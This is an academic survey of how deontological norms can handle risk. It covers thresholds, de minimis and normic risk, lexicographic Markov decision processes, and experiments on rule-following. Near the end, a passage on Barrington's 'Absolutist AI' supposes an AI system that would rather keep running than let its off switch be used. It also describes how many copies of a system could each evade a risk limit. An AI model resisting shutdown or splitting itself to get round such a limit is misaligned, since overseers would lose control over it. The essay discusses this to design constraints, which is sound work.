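If an agent could be certain that an act did not break her norm, she could refuse any risk of breaking it without giving up everything else. The doctrine of double effect seems to make this possible, because it forbids harming innocent people intentionally but can permit causing the same harm as a side effect. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory can't be sure that no civilians will die, but he may be sure that he doesn't intend to kill any.

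Huemer reports that Smith and Jackson doubt whether people can be certain even of their own intentions, since some intentions may be unconscious. He thinks a defender could avoid this problem by counting only conscious ones. His more serious objection is that a pilot who intends to harm a particular person may not know whether that person is innocent. The defender then has to say how likely innocence must be before the doctrine forbids the harm, and has the same three answers to choose from.

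The doctrine would excuse too much if its defender limited it to acts that aim at harming *someone innocent*, described in that way. A pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrendering could say that he didn't care whether the inhabitants were innocent, because killing soldiers would have frightened the enemy just as well. Likewise, the clerk would be allowed to sign a form she thought was probably false, as long as she aimed only at the 500.

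In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Sergio Tenenbaum questions a common assumption behind the objection, that a risky choice can be treated as a choice between certain outcomes, with each outcome's moral weight multiplied by its probability. He argues that an agent who doesn't know what she can bring about has different actions available to her than one who does. The clerk falsifies a record when she invents a figure, but when she signs an unread form, she can't choose to make a false entry or a true one. She can only choose to sign without reading, so we should ask whether doing that is wrong. It may be a kind of carelessness with its own rules, rather than a lie given a hundredth of its usual moral weight.

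This fits how people talk about negligence, and it explains why a duty of honesty doesn't itself include a formula for risk. But a rule against carelessness must also take account of probability, because signing without reading seems much worse when 40% of the forms are false than when one in a million is. If the rule sets a sharp limit on risk, we can ask whether the clerk may sign two forms that each fall just below it.

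### A threshold without an exchange rate

A threshold also looks arbitrary, since nothing in the norm seems to favour 95% over 94%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), Christian Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. To use this test, we only need to rank the possible results, without saying how much worse one is than another.

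To apply this to a single skier, let q be the probability that he is innocent. Suppose shooting him is required if he is guilty and forbidden if he is innocent. Killing an innocent person is the worst result, failing to save the people below is a lesser wrong, and doing what duty requires is best.

| Option | Chance of doing what duty requires | Chance of the lesser wrong | Chance of the worst wrong |
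|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 1 − q | 0 | q |
| Hold fire | q | 1 − q | 0 |

Holding fire always has the better chance of avoiding the worst wrong, and if q is at least 0.5, it also has at least as good a chance of doing what duty requires. So holding fire dominates shooting if the skier is at least as likely to be innocent as guilty. Below that threshold, neither option dominates. Setting the threshold doesn't require a number for how bad killing is.

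Tarsney also answers the problem of combining permissions. He points out that, on a deontological view, we evaluate an act relative to the situation in which someone chooses it. The agent chooses each shooting in a separate situation, so the verdict on choosing both at once need not match the two separate verdicts.

The derived threshold is not arbitrary, but it is permissive in this simple case. If the skier is 49% likely to be innocent, stochastic dominance does not forbid shooting him. Most people who believe in an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent would want much better evidence of guilt. To get a stricter threshold, they would need different assumptions about how the results rank, or a further principle that accounts for how bad the worst wrong is.

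The clerk could also use a threshold as a filter. She would first strike out every option with more than, say, a 0.5% chance of a false entry, then choose the remaining option with the highest expected utility. This resembles the constraint that Sen's agent imposes on herself, except that it applies to risks. The filter rules out signing the 1% form, but if every option is above the limit, it leaves her with nothing to choose from. The result also depends on how the forms are grouped. Two forms that each carry a 0.4% risk both pass if they come one at a time, but fail if she must sign or refuse them as a bundle, because their combined risk is nearly 0.8%.

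### A threshold from a ceiling

Capping the lower value, as Lazar and Lee-Stronach do in their defence of absolutism, also produces a threshold. Martin Smith cites two later discussions of this general strategy, D Black's *Absolute Prohibitions under Risk* (2020) and *Absolutism and Its Limits* (2023) by John Hawthorne, Yoaav Isaacs and Clayton Littlejohn.

To see how a ceiling deals with the skiers, suppose killing an innocent person has a disutility of 2,000, and all the good that shooting could do has a total value of less than 100. No benefit can then justify a risk above 5%, which matches the 0.95 threshold. Shooting one skier has an expected disutility of 0.04 × 2,000 = 80. If saving the people he threatens has a value of 90, one should shoot. Shooting both has an expected disutility of 160, but the total benefit stays below 100, so one should not shoot both.

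This result doesn't violate Huemer's principle. Once the first skier is dead, saving the second group adds less than 10 to the total, so it is no longer true that shooting the second skier is right whether or not one shoots the first. But the theory reaches this result by treating the second group's lives as worth only about a ninth as much as the first group's, which is the same unfairness Smith objected to in the headache case.

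### Leaving small risks out

Martin Smith keeps the strict ranking and changes how it handles risk. In his opening example, your friend has a headache, and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, with a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident. If a death has the utility (−1, 0) and a headache has the utility (0, −1), driving has an expected utility of (−0.0000001, 0). This ranks below leaving your friend with a headache, and it would still rank below leaving a billion people with headaches. Many people who put life strictly above headaches would make the drive anyway.

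Smith takes up a solution from Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), which combines ranked lists of utilities with the idea of a de minimis risk, one small enough to leave out of the decision. On Smith's reading, the strict ranking means that a headache begins to matter morally once we have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, not that a headache is infinitely less bad than a death. If those precautions can leave a very small risk, headaches can matter even when nobody is perfectly safe.

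In Smith's version, the agent lists the possible outcomes of each act and strikes out any whose probability is below the threshold. She then scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, calculates each act's list of expected utilities, and compares the lists from the first entry down. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, she strikes out the fatal accident. Driving then scores (0, 0), which is better than (0, −1). A certain death is never struck out, so it remains worse than any number of headaches.

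This makes it permissible to ignore small risks, but not compulsory. Smith leaves open whether you may also take the risk into account and stay at home. He argues that even someone with unlimited time and intelligence could have a reason to ignore small risks. If you treat a trip to the pharmacy as a matter of life and death, your friend's headache stops counting, even though it is a real reason to go.

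Lee-Stronach would remove the small risks before the calculation begins, so that they never appear among the possible outcomes. Smith prefers to keep them on the list and let the decision rule ignore them, because new evidence can make a small risk large. Suppose the clerk has a form with a 99% chance of being fully accurate, a 0.99% chance of containing a harmless misspelling, and a 0.01% chance of being false. Her threshold is 0.1%, so she ignores the last possibility. Then a colleague tells her that the form is not fully accurate. The chance that it is false rises to

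0.01 / (0.99 + 0.01) = 1%

This is above her threshold, so she now has to count it. If she had left the possibility out of her model, she could not have worked out the new figure. Smith and Lee-Stronach agree that the threshold itself can also change, for example when more is at stake or when there is less time to decide.

### Ten million pills

Ignoring small risks creates a problem that ordinary expected utility does not have. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical-looking pills, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. If you give your friend a random pill, the chance of killing him is 1 in 10 million. This is below the threshold of 1 in 5 million, so you may give him one.

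Now suppose that ten of the pills are poisoned. The chance of killing him is 1 in a million, which is above the threshold, so it seems that you may not give him a pill. But we could treat poisoning him with each of the ten pills as a separate outcome. Each outcome then has a probability of only 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold, so you may ignore them all and hand over a pill.

Ordinary expected utility and lists of expected utilities give the same answer under both descriptions, because ten risks of 1 in 10 million add up to one of 1 in a million. A threshold can give different answers because it removes improbable outcomes before adding up the risks, so anyone who uses one needs a rule for how finely to divide outcomes.

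One possible rule groups outcomes that are equally good or bad. All ten poisonings then count as one outcome, and you may not hand over a pill. But suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two, the third three, and so on up to ten. These outcomes are not equally bad, so the rule counts them separately, and each one falls below the threshold. The rule would therefore forbid handing over a pill that could kill only one person, but permit handing over one that could kill up to ten.

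Another possible rule, dividing outcomes as finely as we can because a more detailed description leaves less out, would make us ignore everything that could happen. We would have to list each of the 9,999,990 painkillers in the pile separately too, so each of the 10 million outcomes would have a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold. We would then be calculating the value of handing over a pill on the assumption that you hand over none of the pills, and that calculation has no answer.

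Smith shows that the problem with the pile of pills is general. As long as we can always divide an outcome into less probable ones, we can describe any act so that each of its outcomes is negligible.

Lee-Stronach foresaw the collapse and proposed treating an outcome as negligible only if it is much less probable than the most likely outcome of the same act. The most likely outcome is then never negligible, so at least one outcome always remains.

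The answer still depends on how we describe the outcomes. In the example of the pile with one poisoned pill, if we group the painkillers together as "he gets a painkiller", that outcome is almost 10 million times as likely as poisoning, so poisoning is negligible. If we list the painkillers one by one, each is exactly as likely as the poison, so poisoning is not negligible. Smith proves that the result can keep changing in this way indefinitely as the descriptions get finer.

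He thinks the difficulty comes from treating risk as a quantity that we can divide. Suppose that an hour without protection in a quarantine ward carries an 80% chance of infection. Divided evenly among the 3,600 seconds, this is a chance of 1 in 4,500 for each second. If a visitor may ignore the risk in the first second, then by the same reasoning she may ignore it in every other second, and she ends up ignoring the risk of the whole hour.

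### Abnormality instead of improbability

Smith suggests deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. He calls risk measured this way normic risk. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation, given the agent's evidence.

Suppose you are sober and rested, your car is in good order, and the pharmacy is close. If the drive ends in a fatal crash, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes or a sudden loss of consciousness. No such explanation is needed if you pick a pill at random from a pile containing a poisoned one and your friend gets the poisoned pill. The crash is therefore abnormal and the poisoning is not, even though both can have a probability of 1 in 10 million.

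Smith gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, which is a whole number starting from 0 for the most normal outcomes. The important difference from probability is how "or" works. The probability that one of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities. Its abnormality is the lower of their two degrees:

abnormality(X or Y) = the smaller of abnormality(X) and abnormality(Y)

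If a blackout at the wheel has degree 2 and sabotaged brakes have degree 4, then "a blackout or sabotaged brakes" has degree 2, because we only need to explain the less strange of the two.

In Smith's full theory, the agent ignores outcomes whose abnormality is above a threshold and uses probabilities to calculate expected utilities from the rest. The theory therefore measures risk by both abnormality and probability.

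This prevents the collapse. When an agent performs an act, one of the act's possible outcomes must occur, so "one of them occurs" needs no explanation and has degree 0. By the rule for "or", at least one of the individual outcomes must also have degree 0, which means the agent can never ignore them all. In the pile of pills, every pill is as normal a choice as any other, so each has degree 0 and none is negligible, however finely we describe them.

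| Act | Chance of a death | Ignoring chances below 1 in 5 million | Ignoring abnormal outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the pharmacy | 1 in 10 million | permitted | permitted |
| Hand over a pill, 1 poisoned | 1 in 10 million | permitted | forbidden |
| Hand over a pill, 10 poisoned, grouped as one outcome | 1 in a million | forbidden | forbidden |
| Hand over a pill, 10 poisoned, as ten outcomes | 1 in 10 million each | permitted | forbidden |
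| Hand over a pill, 10 poisoned, every pill its own outcome | 1 in 10 million each | no answer | forbidden |

How the outcomes are described can still make some difference to the risk. "The form is false" could come about through an ordinary typing error, which is normal, or through an elaborate forgery, which is not. If the clerk treats these as one outcome, that outcome is normal and she counts its whole probability. If she separates them, she may ignore the forgery, and the risk she counts is slightly smaller. But Smith proves that one can always reach a point where no outcome mixes more and less abnormal ways of coming about, and that dividing outcomes further then changes nothing.

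The clerk should therefore refuse to sign the form if all she knows is that one in a hundred such forms is inaccurate. An error in hers would need no special explanation, so she has to count the risk. Suppose instead that a careful colleague has compared the form with the original documents and initialled each line. If it is still inaccurate, something must have gone wrong, and she may be able to ignore that possibility. This agrees with the ordinary view that relying on a colleague's check is different from taking a chance.

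In the skier case, the theory's verdict depends on where the 96% comes from. If the only evidence is that 96 of every 100 people on the slope are attackers, an innocent skier would not be abnormal, and one may not shoot. If someone heard the skier announce his plan, his innocence would need explaining, so it would be abnormal. If each skier's innocence is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the possibility that the first or the second is innocent, because that possibility is exactly as abnormal as whichever skier's innocence is less abnormal. So if one may shoot each skier, one may also shoot both.

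The drawback of Smith's theory is that it permits no random risk, however small. If the pile held a billion pills and only one was poisoned, the theory would still forbid handing one over to cure a headache, although driving to the pharmacy would be a hundred times more likely to kill someone. A person who cares about life above all else might reasonably prefer handing over the pill because it is safer than the drive.

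### Crossing the street for $10

The street-crossing argument for the continuity axiom was that people who would refuse to gamble their lives for $10, at any odds, still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Smith answers that the two choices are not equivalent. In the gamble, a random process kills a certain proportion of participants, and a death would need no special explanation. If a car kills someone carefully crossing a quiet street, something must have gone wrong. A person can therefore consistently ignore the risk of crossing but not the risk in the gamble. This also explains why she would refuse to run across a motorway for $10, since being hit there would be no surprise.

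Expected-utility theory cannot represent any difference between the choices if their outcomes and probabilities are the same. But the comparison was supposed to give us a reason to accept continuity, which is one of the theory's axioms. Smith objects that assuming the theory to defend its axiom is circular.

His reply successfully defends consistency, but it doesn't help someone who weighs every risk of death by its probability alone, since she still has no good reason to cross the street. It also doesn't show that people actually distinguish the two cases by abnormality. They may cross because they are used to streets, or because they never think about the danger.

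### Probable outcomes that do not count

Keeping abnormality separate from probability saves the theory from collapse, but it also means that an outcome can be quite probable and still be abnormal enough to ignore. Smith finds this troubling and leaves a full treatment for later work. He suggests that the agent could avoid the problem in practice by using a more demanding threshold when the stakes are high, and he repeats that she is never obliged to ignore a risk.

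Suppose a delivery firm plans 10 million drives like the one to the pharmacy, each with an independent 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash. The chance of at least one fatal crash is about 63%. But by the rule for "or", "a fatal crash on the first drive, or the second, and so on" is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of the individual crashes. So if the firm may ignore the possibility of a crash on each drive, it may also ignore the possibility of a crash on any of them.

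The firm's managers might object that a fatal crash somewhere in 10 million drives would be perfectly normal. If they are right, the rule for "or" implies that a crash on at least one particular drive would be normal. Since the drives are all alike, a crash on any of them would then be normal, and the firm could not ignore the risk of even a single drive.

If the firm had a more demanding threshold than a lone driver, it would have to count the deaths. But if it ranks life strictly above everything that deliveries achieve, it must then cancel all 10 million drives. Similarly, a court that counted every risk of convicting an innocent person would have to stop convicting anyone.

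## Does a strict ranking still work over a sequence of decisions?

The court, the delivery firm and the clerk all face long series of decisions. Signing a form today may change which forms reach the clerk's desk tomorrow. The standard model of such a series is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, such as having a certain pile of forms, and picks one of the actions available there. Chance then determines the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each step also brings a reward, a number for how good that step was, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 two steps later. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

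### Preferences that ignore the past

To fit a strict ranking into this model, Shakerinava and colleagues let each step produce an event, such as "signed an accurate form", and give the agent preferences among lotteries over whole sequences of events. They keep Hausner's three axioms and add one called memorylessness. Under memorylessness, putting the same event in front of every possible future either leaves all the agent's preferences between futures unchanged or makes her indifferent between all of them. An event that makes her indifferent is terminal, because nothing after it matters to her.

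A clerk who counts her false entries satisfies the axiom, because she minds the eleventh as much as the first. A clerk who cares only about her worst lie does not, because after one big lie she no longer minds smaller ones. Planning algorithms can still handle preferences like hers. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), the most important objective depends on the worst single moment of a journey, and the algorithm handles this by including the worst moment so far in the state.

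Given the four axioms, rewards are lists, and we can work out the utility of a sequence one event at a time. Let the future have the utility (v₁, v₂). If we put an event in front of it, the new utility is

u₁ = r₁ + a × v₁

u₂ = r₂ + d × v₁ + c × v₂

Here (r₁, r₂) is the event's reward. The multipliers a and c are positive unless the event is terminal, in which case a, c and d are all zero. The term d × v₁ appears because we can add it to a list of utilities without changing any preferences. If an event doesn't change the agent's preferences among futures, the utilities before and after it represent the same ranking, so they can differ only in ways that preserve that ranking.

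### One intolerable outcome

The formula becomes simpler if one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than none, as in the Safety First axiom. The top entry is then minus the chance of ever reaching that outcome. For a safe event with reward r and discount factor γ,

u₁ = v₁

u₂ = (1 + v₁) × r + γ × v₂

Suppose the future carries a 0.1 chance of the intolerable outcome and has a second entry of 5, so its utility is (−0.1, 5). A present reward of 2, with no discounting, gives

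(−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 5) = (−0.1, 6.8)

The present reward of 2 adds only 1.8 because the intolerable outcome has utility (−1, 0) whatever good things came before it, so the reward counts only in the nine cases out of ten that end safely.

If the action also has a 5% chance of causing the disaster immediately, we average the two possibilities:

0.95 × (−0.1, 6.8) + 0.05 × (−1, 0) = (−0.145, 6.46)

An action that scored (−0.14, 0) would still be better.

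### One policy for every starting point

In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some fixed policy is best from every starting state. The agent doesn't need to randomise or remember how she reached her current state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same is true of strict rankings. In each state, we remove every action that is not among the best by the top entry. All policies that use only the remaining actions tie on that entry, so we can choose among them by the second entry as if it were an ordinary reward, and so on down the list.

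The proof assumes that the multiplier on each entry is below 1. With a single intolerable outcome, the multiplier on the top entry is exactly 1, because a disaster next year is as bad as one today. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this case, but its conclusion still holds if the agent discounts the lower value. Suppose she always picks an action that keeps the lowest achievable chance of disaster from rising on average. Then the chance that a disaster has happened by any given date can't exceed the lowest chance she could have achieved from the start. She can use the lower value to choose among such actions, as before.

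Constrained problems, in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within fixed limits, behave differently. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, gives a two-state example that we adapt to the clerk. On some days she finds an old error and corrects it, which earns her department 500. On the other days someone offers the department 500 for a false entry, and she can accept or refuse. Her expected number of false entries must not exceed her expected number of corrections. We consider a single day, before she knows which kind it will be.

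| Chance that the day brings an offer | Best chance of accepting the offer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 80% | 25% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 50% or less | 100% |

If the chance of an offer is 80%, she expects 0.2 corrections, so she can accept a quarter of the offers. Her department then gets 200 on average, compared with 100 if she always refused. Always accepting would break the constraint, so her best policy is to randomise. Randomising can be hard to defend to the people it affects, but even finding out whether any policy without it satisfies the constraints is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is fast on all large problems.

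Her best policy also depends on how likely today was, at the start, to be a day for corrections, even though she already knows it isn't one when she gets an offer. A clerk who ranks the number of corrections minus the number of false entries strictly above money refuses every offer, whatever the starting chances were.

Shakerinava and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that strict rankings violate only the continuity axiom, while constrained problems also violate independence. The clerk in the example violates independence because she prefers refusing an offer when it is certain, but prefers accepting it when each option is mixed with an even chance of a correction.

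We can't fix this by giving false entries a weight. If the weight is below 500, she accepts every offer, and if it is above 500, she refuses them all. At exactly 500 she is indifferent, so the weight gives her no reason to accept a quarter of the offers instead of all or none.

### Past an unsafe region

Shakerinava and colleagues also compare constraints, penalties and strict rankings for an agent that must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. A shorter path is better, and the risk is the length of the path inside the region. We can assign a length and a risk to each of three possible paths.

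| Path | Length in km | Km inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 2 |
| Across a corner | 12 | 0.5 |
| All the way round | 13 | 0 |

With a strict ranking, the agent goes all the way round the region, since that path has the least risk. With a constraint, the agent cuts the corner if it may travel up to half a kilometre inside the region, and goes round if the limit is zero.

With a penalty, the agent's best path depends on the rate. At a rate of 1 for each kilometre inside the region, the straight path is best, with a total cost of 12. At 1.6, the agent cuts the corner, for a total cost of 12.8, and above 2 it goes around the region. In the drawing that Shakerinava and colleagues use, the agent with a penalty goes through the region, but this doesn't show that an agent with a penalty always will.

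If the region grows until every path crosses some of it, no path meets the zero limit, so the constrained problem has no solution. Under the strict ranking, the best path is still the one with the least exposure.

### A goal or a command?

In the model with one intolerable outcome, the agent minimises the total chance of ever reaching that outcome by any route. This makes avoiding it a goal to promote rather than a norm to honour. Suppose the intolerable outcome is that the clerk makes a false entry, and she has a 2% chance of making one by accident this year. If she signs one unread form today, which carries a 1% risk of a false entry, her manager will move her to a desk where she makes no entries. Under the model, she should sign, but a norm against signing unread forms forbids it. Counting each false entry separately doesn't remove the conflict, because she would still make one today to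 prevent five on Friday.

To express "do not do this now", the top entry would have to count only the present act, which means setting the multiplier a to zero. Memorylessness rules this out for any event that isn't terminal, because the clerk's preferences about Friday's entries would again change during the week.

A small positive multiplier comes closer. Suppose the clerk can make at most one false entry a day, and each day's delay multiplies its weight by 0.4. A false entry today counts as 1, while one on every later day, forever, adds up to

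0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 2/3

She therefore never makes a false entry today to prevent later ones. She also discounts the same way every day, so she doesn't change her mind on Friday. Under these assumptions, discounting avoids the problem that kept the other attempts from giving her one lasting utility function.

But the method has strange consequences of its own. If she can't avoid making a false entry, she will pay any sum to put it off until tomorrow. She will also accept a 30% risk of a false entry today to prevent a certain one tomorrow, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. And if there is no limit on how many she could make in a day, enough of them tomorrow can outweigh one today. The method also depends on treating false entries as less serious the later they come, but that isn't why an honest clerk refuses to make one now.

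A simpler approach is to remove the forbidden act from the available actions. A Markov decision process can have different actions in different states, provided that each state has at least one. If we delete "falsify a record" wherever it appears, the clerk can't choose it, however many false entries it would prevent. She then chooses among the remaining actions as in any ordinary decision problem, much like Sen's agent, who first removes the options her norm forbids. This expresses the command exactly, but someone must decide beforehand which acts to delete, including whether to delete "sign without reading". It also fails in a moral dilemma where every available act is forbidden, because deleting them all would leave no action to choose.

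### Planning and learning with ranked values

Computer scientists who build planners often relax the ranking. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, thought that a strict order could be "too rigid", because it doesn't allow a minimal risk for a large saving. Their method lets the agent fall short of the best result on a higher value by a set amount, called slack, to do better on a lower one. They also let the order depend on the state. When the driver is tired, for example, the top priority might be roads where the car can drive itself, with no slack. When the driver is alert, it might be travel time, with a few extra minutes allowed for more automated driving.

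To keep the total loss within the slack, Wray and colleagues give each decision a small share of it. If the total is 10 minutes and the discount factor is 0.9, each decision may lose 1 minute, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This guarantees that the total stays within the slack, but it also forbids a single detour that loses 5 minutes, even if the driver never deviates again. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), note that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that respects the total slack.

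Slack also makes randomising useful again. In an example from Miura and colleagues, one route costs 0 on the higher value and 1 on the lower, and a second route does the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second route 30% of the time, which cuts the expected cost on the lower value to 0.7. Without randomising, the agent has to take the first route every time, and that cost stays at 1. Randomising helps because slack turns the choice about the lower value into a constrained problem. Slack sets the limit relative to the best achievable result, so the limit can always be met, while a fixed limit may be impossible to meet.

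These methods assume that the planner knows the probabilities, but in reinforcement learning an agent has to learn from experience which actions bring reward. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed algorithms that learn to maximise a first reward, then a second as far as the first allows, and so on, and proved convergence results for them. Their definitions permit a tolerance at each level, which is useful because a learning agent's estimates almost never tie exactly. The tolerance is measured from the best policy, which avoids the cycles that arise when an agent ignores small differences between pairs of options.

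Several later methods adjust a policy in small steps. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates a direction of improvement for each objective and combines these directions by priority, though errors in estimating them may make the combined direction wrong. *LPPG-RL* (2025) takes a similar approach, since mapping every trade-off and then searching for the strict optimum requires much more computation as objectives are added. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the order of objectives change with the context and ranks the contexts to settle conflicts between them. *LexiSafe* (2026) learns from stored data and puts safety first, but it has to learn the limits of safe behaviour from the same data, so its top priority is an estimate of safety.

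Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for training artificial agents with absolute constraints. A system that concludes it should kill millions of people is much more likely to have faulty goals than to be right, so a ban should improve its behaviour. A duty not to interfere with its off switch could also bind a system that would rather keep running. Barrington ranks duty strictly above other values but rounds the expected violations before comparing them, so that the system can still take ordinary risks. If it rounds expected deaths to the nearest tenth, a 1% chance of killing someone rounds to zero, and the system may take that risk if the benefits are large enough. But a hundred such acts, each endangering a different person, would kill one person on average. Barrington suggests finer rounding once the system has already taken some risk. Its preferences are then no longer memoryless,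 because what it may do today depends on a record of its past risks. That record must cover everything the system does. If a hundred copies of it each start with an empty record, each can take a 1% risk without breaking the rule.

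## Do people rank norms this way?

The clerk is invented, and real people may treat their norms differently. We can test whether people value compliance for its own sake by seeing whether they give up money to follow a norm when following it achieves nothing else. If they weight compliance steeply, they should keep following the norm as the price rises, and if they rank it strictly, they should follow it at any price. Researchers have plenty of evidence that people value compliance, but much less on how highly they rank it.

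### Waiting at a red light

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016), in *Norms make preferences social*, used an experiment to measure how much individuals care about norms. A participant controls a stick figure that walks across a screen past five traffic lights. She starts with a sum of money and loses a little for every second the walk takes. The stated rule is to wait at each red light until it turns green, but there is no penalty for walking on. They found that people's sensitivity to norms helped explain how they behaved in games about sharing, trust and cooperation.

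Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, report that 62.5% of people followed the rule in the original experiment. Their four series of experiments had 14,034 participants, nearly all online, and included a shorter version with one light. In that version, each person started with $1 and lost 5 cents a second until the light turned green after 12 seconds, so waiting for green, as the rule required, cost 60 cents. Waiting helped nobody, and each person decided alone.

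Of the 4,970 people who went straight to the task, 70% waited. Another 2,762 first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting or by going, and 58% of them waited. Inattention therefore seems to explain some of the obedience, but most people still obeyed after working out what it would cost them. Habits from real roads don't explain the obedience, since 60% of 1,251 participants also obeyed in a version where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared.

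Even someone alone at a screen may follow a rule because she thinks other people would, or would want her to. Gächter and colleagues therefore asked 159 people what they would do depending on how many others obeyed, using five levels. When at most a fifth of the others waited, 28.5% of participants waited too, and when more than four fifths did, 56% waited. One in five waited at every level, and about a third never did. The researchers found similar results when they asked a separate group about other people's disapproval. Across their experiments, they estimate that about 23% of people follow the rule whatever others do or think.

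Another series added further reasons to obey, one at a time.

| What happens to someone who breaks the rule | Share who follow it | Share who follow it whatever others do or think |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps more money | 55% | 27% |
| A charity also loses a $1 donation | 61% | 39% |
| She also has a 10% chance of losing all her earnings | 62% | 41% |
| That chance is 90% | 78% | 57% |

The 27% in the top row have no obvious reason to wait except the rule itself. They come closest to having a utility of compliance, the value that earlier models added to an agent's other utilities. One could object that these participants were only trying to please the researchers who had set the rule. Gächter and colleagues answer that rules are demands for certain behaviour, so a wish to meet the demand is what they wanted to study. That is a fair answer for a study of obedience, but it leaves open whether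 the participants cared about this rule or about being cooperative.

Neither motive had to be strong. Someone who always waited gave up at most about 60 cents, so we know only that obeying was worth at least that much to her.

### Lying about a die roll

Honesty is a more serious norm than waiting for a circle on a screen to change colour. In the most common experiment on lying, a participant rolls a die in private and is paid the number she reports. Nobody can tell whether she lied, but honest reports would average 3.5 across many participants. If everyone reported the number that pays most, the average would be 6.

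*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For the die, that means an average report of about 4.1. We can't tell from the average whether a quarter of people lied as much as they could or nearly everyone exaggerated a little.

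People were about as honest when the payoffs were up to 500 times larger. If everyone had a price for lying and those prices were spread evenly over the range of stakes, many more people would have lied at the highest stakes. One explanation is that most people's prices were either below the smallest stakes or above the largest. Another is that lying feels worse when the gain is greater, an assumption of some recent models of honesty. The comparison is between group averages, so it doesn't show how any one person responds to rising offers.

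To find out why people are honest, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one of them, participants drew from an urn containing high-paying and low-paying results. When the share of high-paying results rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get more money rose by almost 30 percentage points. Someone who minded only the lie itself would have no reason to respond to this change, but someone who cared about her reputation would, because claiming a high-paying result looks less suspicious when most people draw one.

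In another experiment a computer made the draw, so the researchers could check each report. People lied less, even though they were anonymous. Only two of the models tested fitted the results, and both assume that people want to be honest and also to look honest. So people in these experiments give up part of the money to look honest, which is a result of complying with the norm, rather than for the sake of compliance itself.

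The researchers also shifted participants' beliefs about other people's reports by more than 20 percentage points and found no clear effect on lying. In the traffic-light task, by contrast, people who saw others go through the red light were more likely to do the same. Perhaps an arbitrary rule depends on other people's support in a way that honesty doesn't. But watching people break a rule may also have a stronger effect than reading about what they might report.

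### Are some people generally dutiful?

If some people treat norms as commands, we might expect the same people to refuse to break them in many different situations. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, gave 593 participants six decisions in which the better outcome required breaking a norm. Four of the decisions involved a choice between giving 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer and giving 2 euros to another participant. When choosing the charity broke no norm, 93% chose it.

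In one version, a participant could trigger the donation only by lying to someone, who would then lose the 2 euros. In another, she had to declare anonymously that she supported the destruction of the environment. The declaration had no effect on the environment and the researchers promised not to use it for anything else, but 44% refused to make it. In a third, the charity would receive 20 euros instead of 15 if she gave another participant what amounted to a 2-euro bribe, and 20% refused. The participant's own payment was the same whatever she chose, so selfishness cannot explain the refusals.

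To check for confusion, the researchers gave 122 other people versions in which following the norm also led to the better outcome. Between 88% and 96% chose that option. Most people evidently understood the tasks, so inattention can't explain refusal rates as high as 44%.

But refusing in one task only weakly predicted refusing in the others. About 10% of participants never chose duty over the better outcome, half did so two or three times, and almost nobody did so five or six times. By comparison, a person's generosity in one game predicted her generosity in others quite well.

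This is evidence against there being a general type of person who puts duty first. It doesn't rule out strict rankings of particular norms, since a person could refuse to lie no matter what they were offered and not care at all about imaginary traffic lights. A clerk who would never falsify a record might still pay a small bribe to help a sick child.

### Sealed envelopes

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, tried to detect a sense of duty without putting a monetary value on it. A participant has 20 Swiss francs, writes down how much she will give to charity, and seals her decision in an envelope. With a known probability q, the researchers open the envelope and carry out her decision. Otherwise they shred it unread, and the charity gets a fixed amount k.

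Suppose she cares only about who ends up with the money. If she decides to give d, her expected utility is

q × u(20 − d, d) + (1 − q) × u(20 − k, k)

Her decision doesn't affect the second term. In the first term, q multiplies everything equally, which means the donation that is best at one probability is best at every other. So she should write the same number whether the researchers will almost certainly open the envelope or almost certainly shred it.

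Chen and Schonger model someone who cares purely about duty by ranking duty strictly above outcomes. If her duty is to give at least 5 francs, she rules out smaller amounts, then chooses among the rest according to who ends up with the money. Her duty doesn't depend on q because it concerns what she decides, and her choice among the remaining amounts doesn't depend on q for the same reason as before. So she too should write the same number whatever q is.

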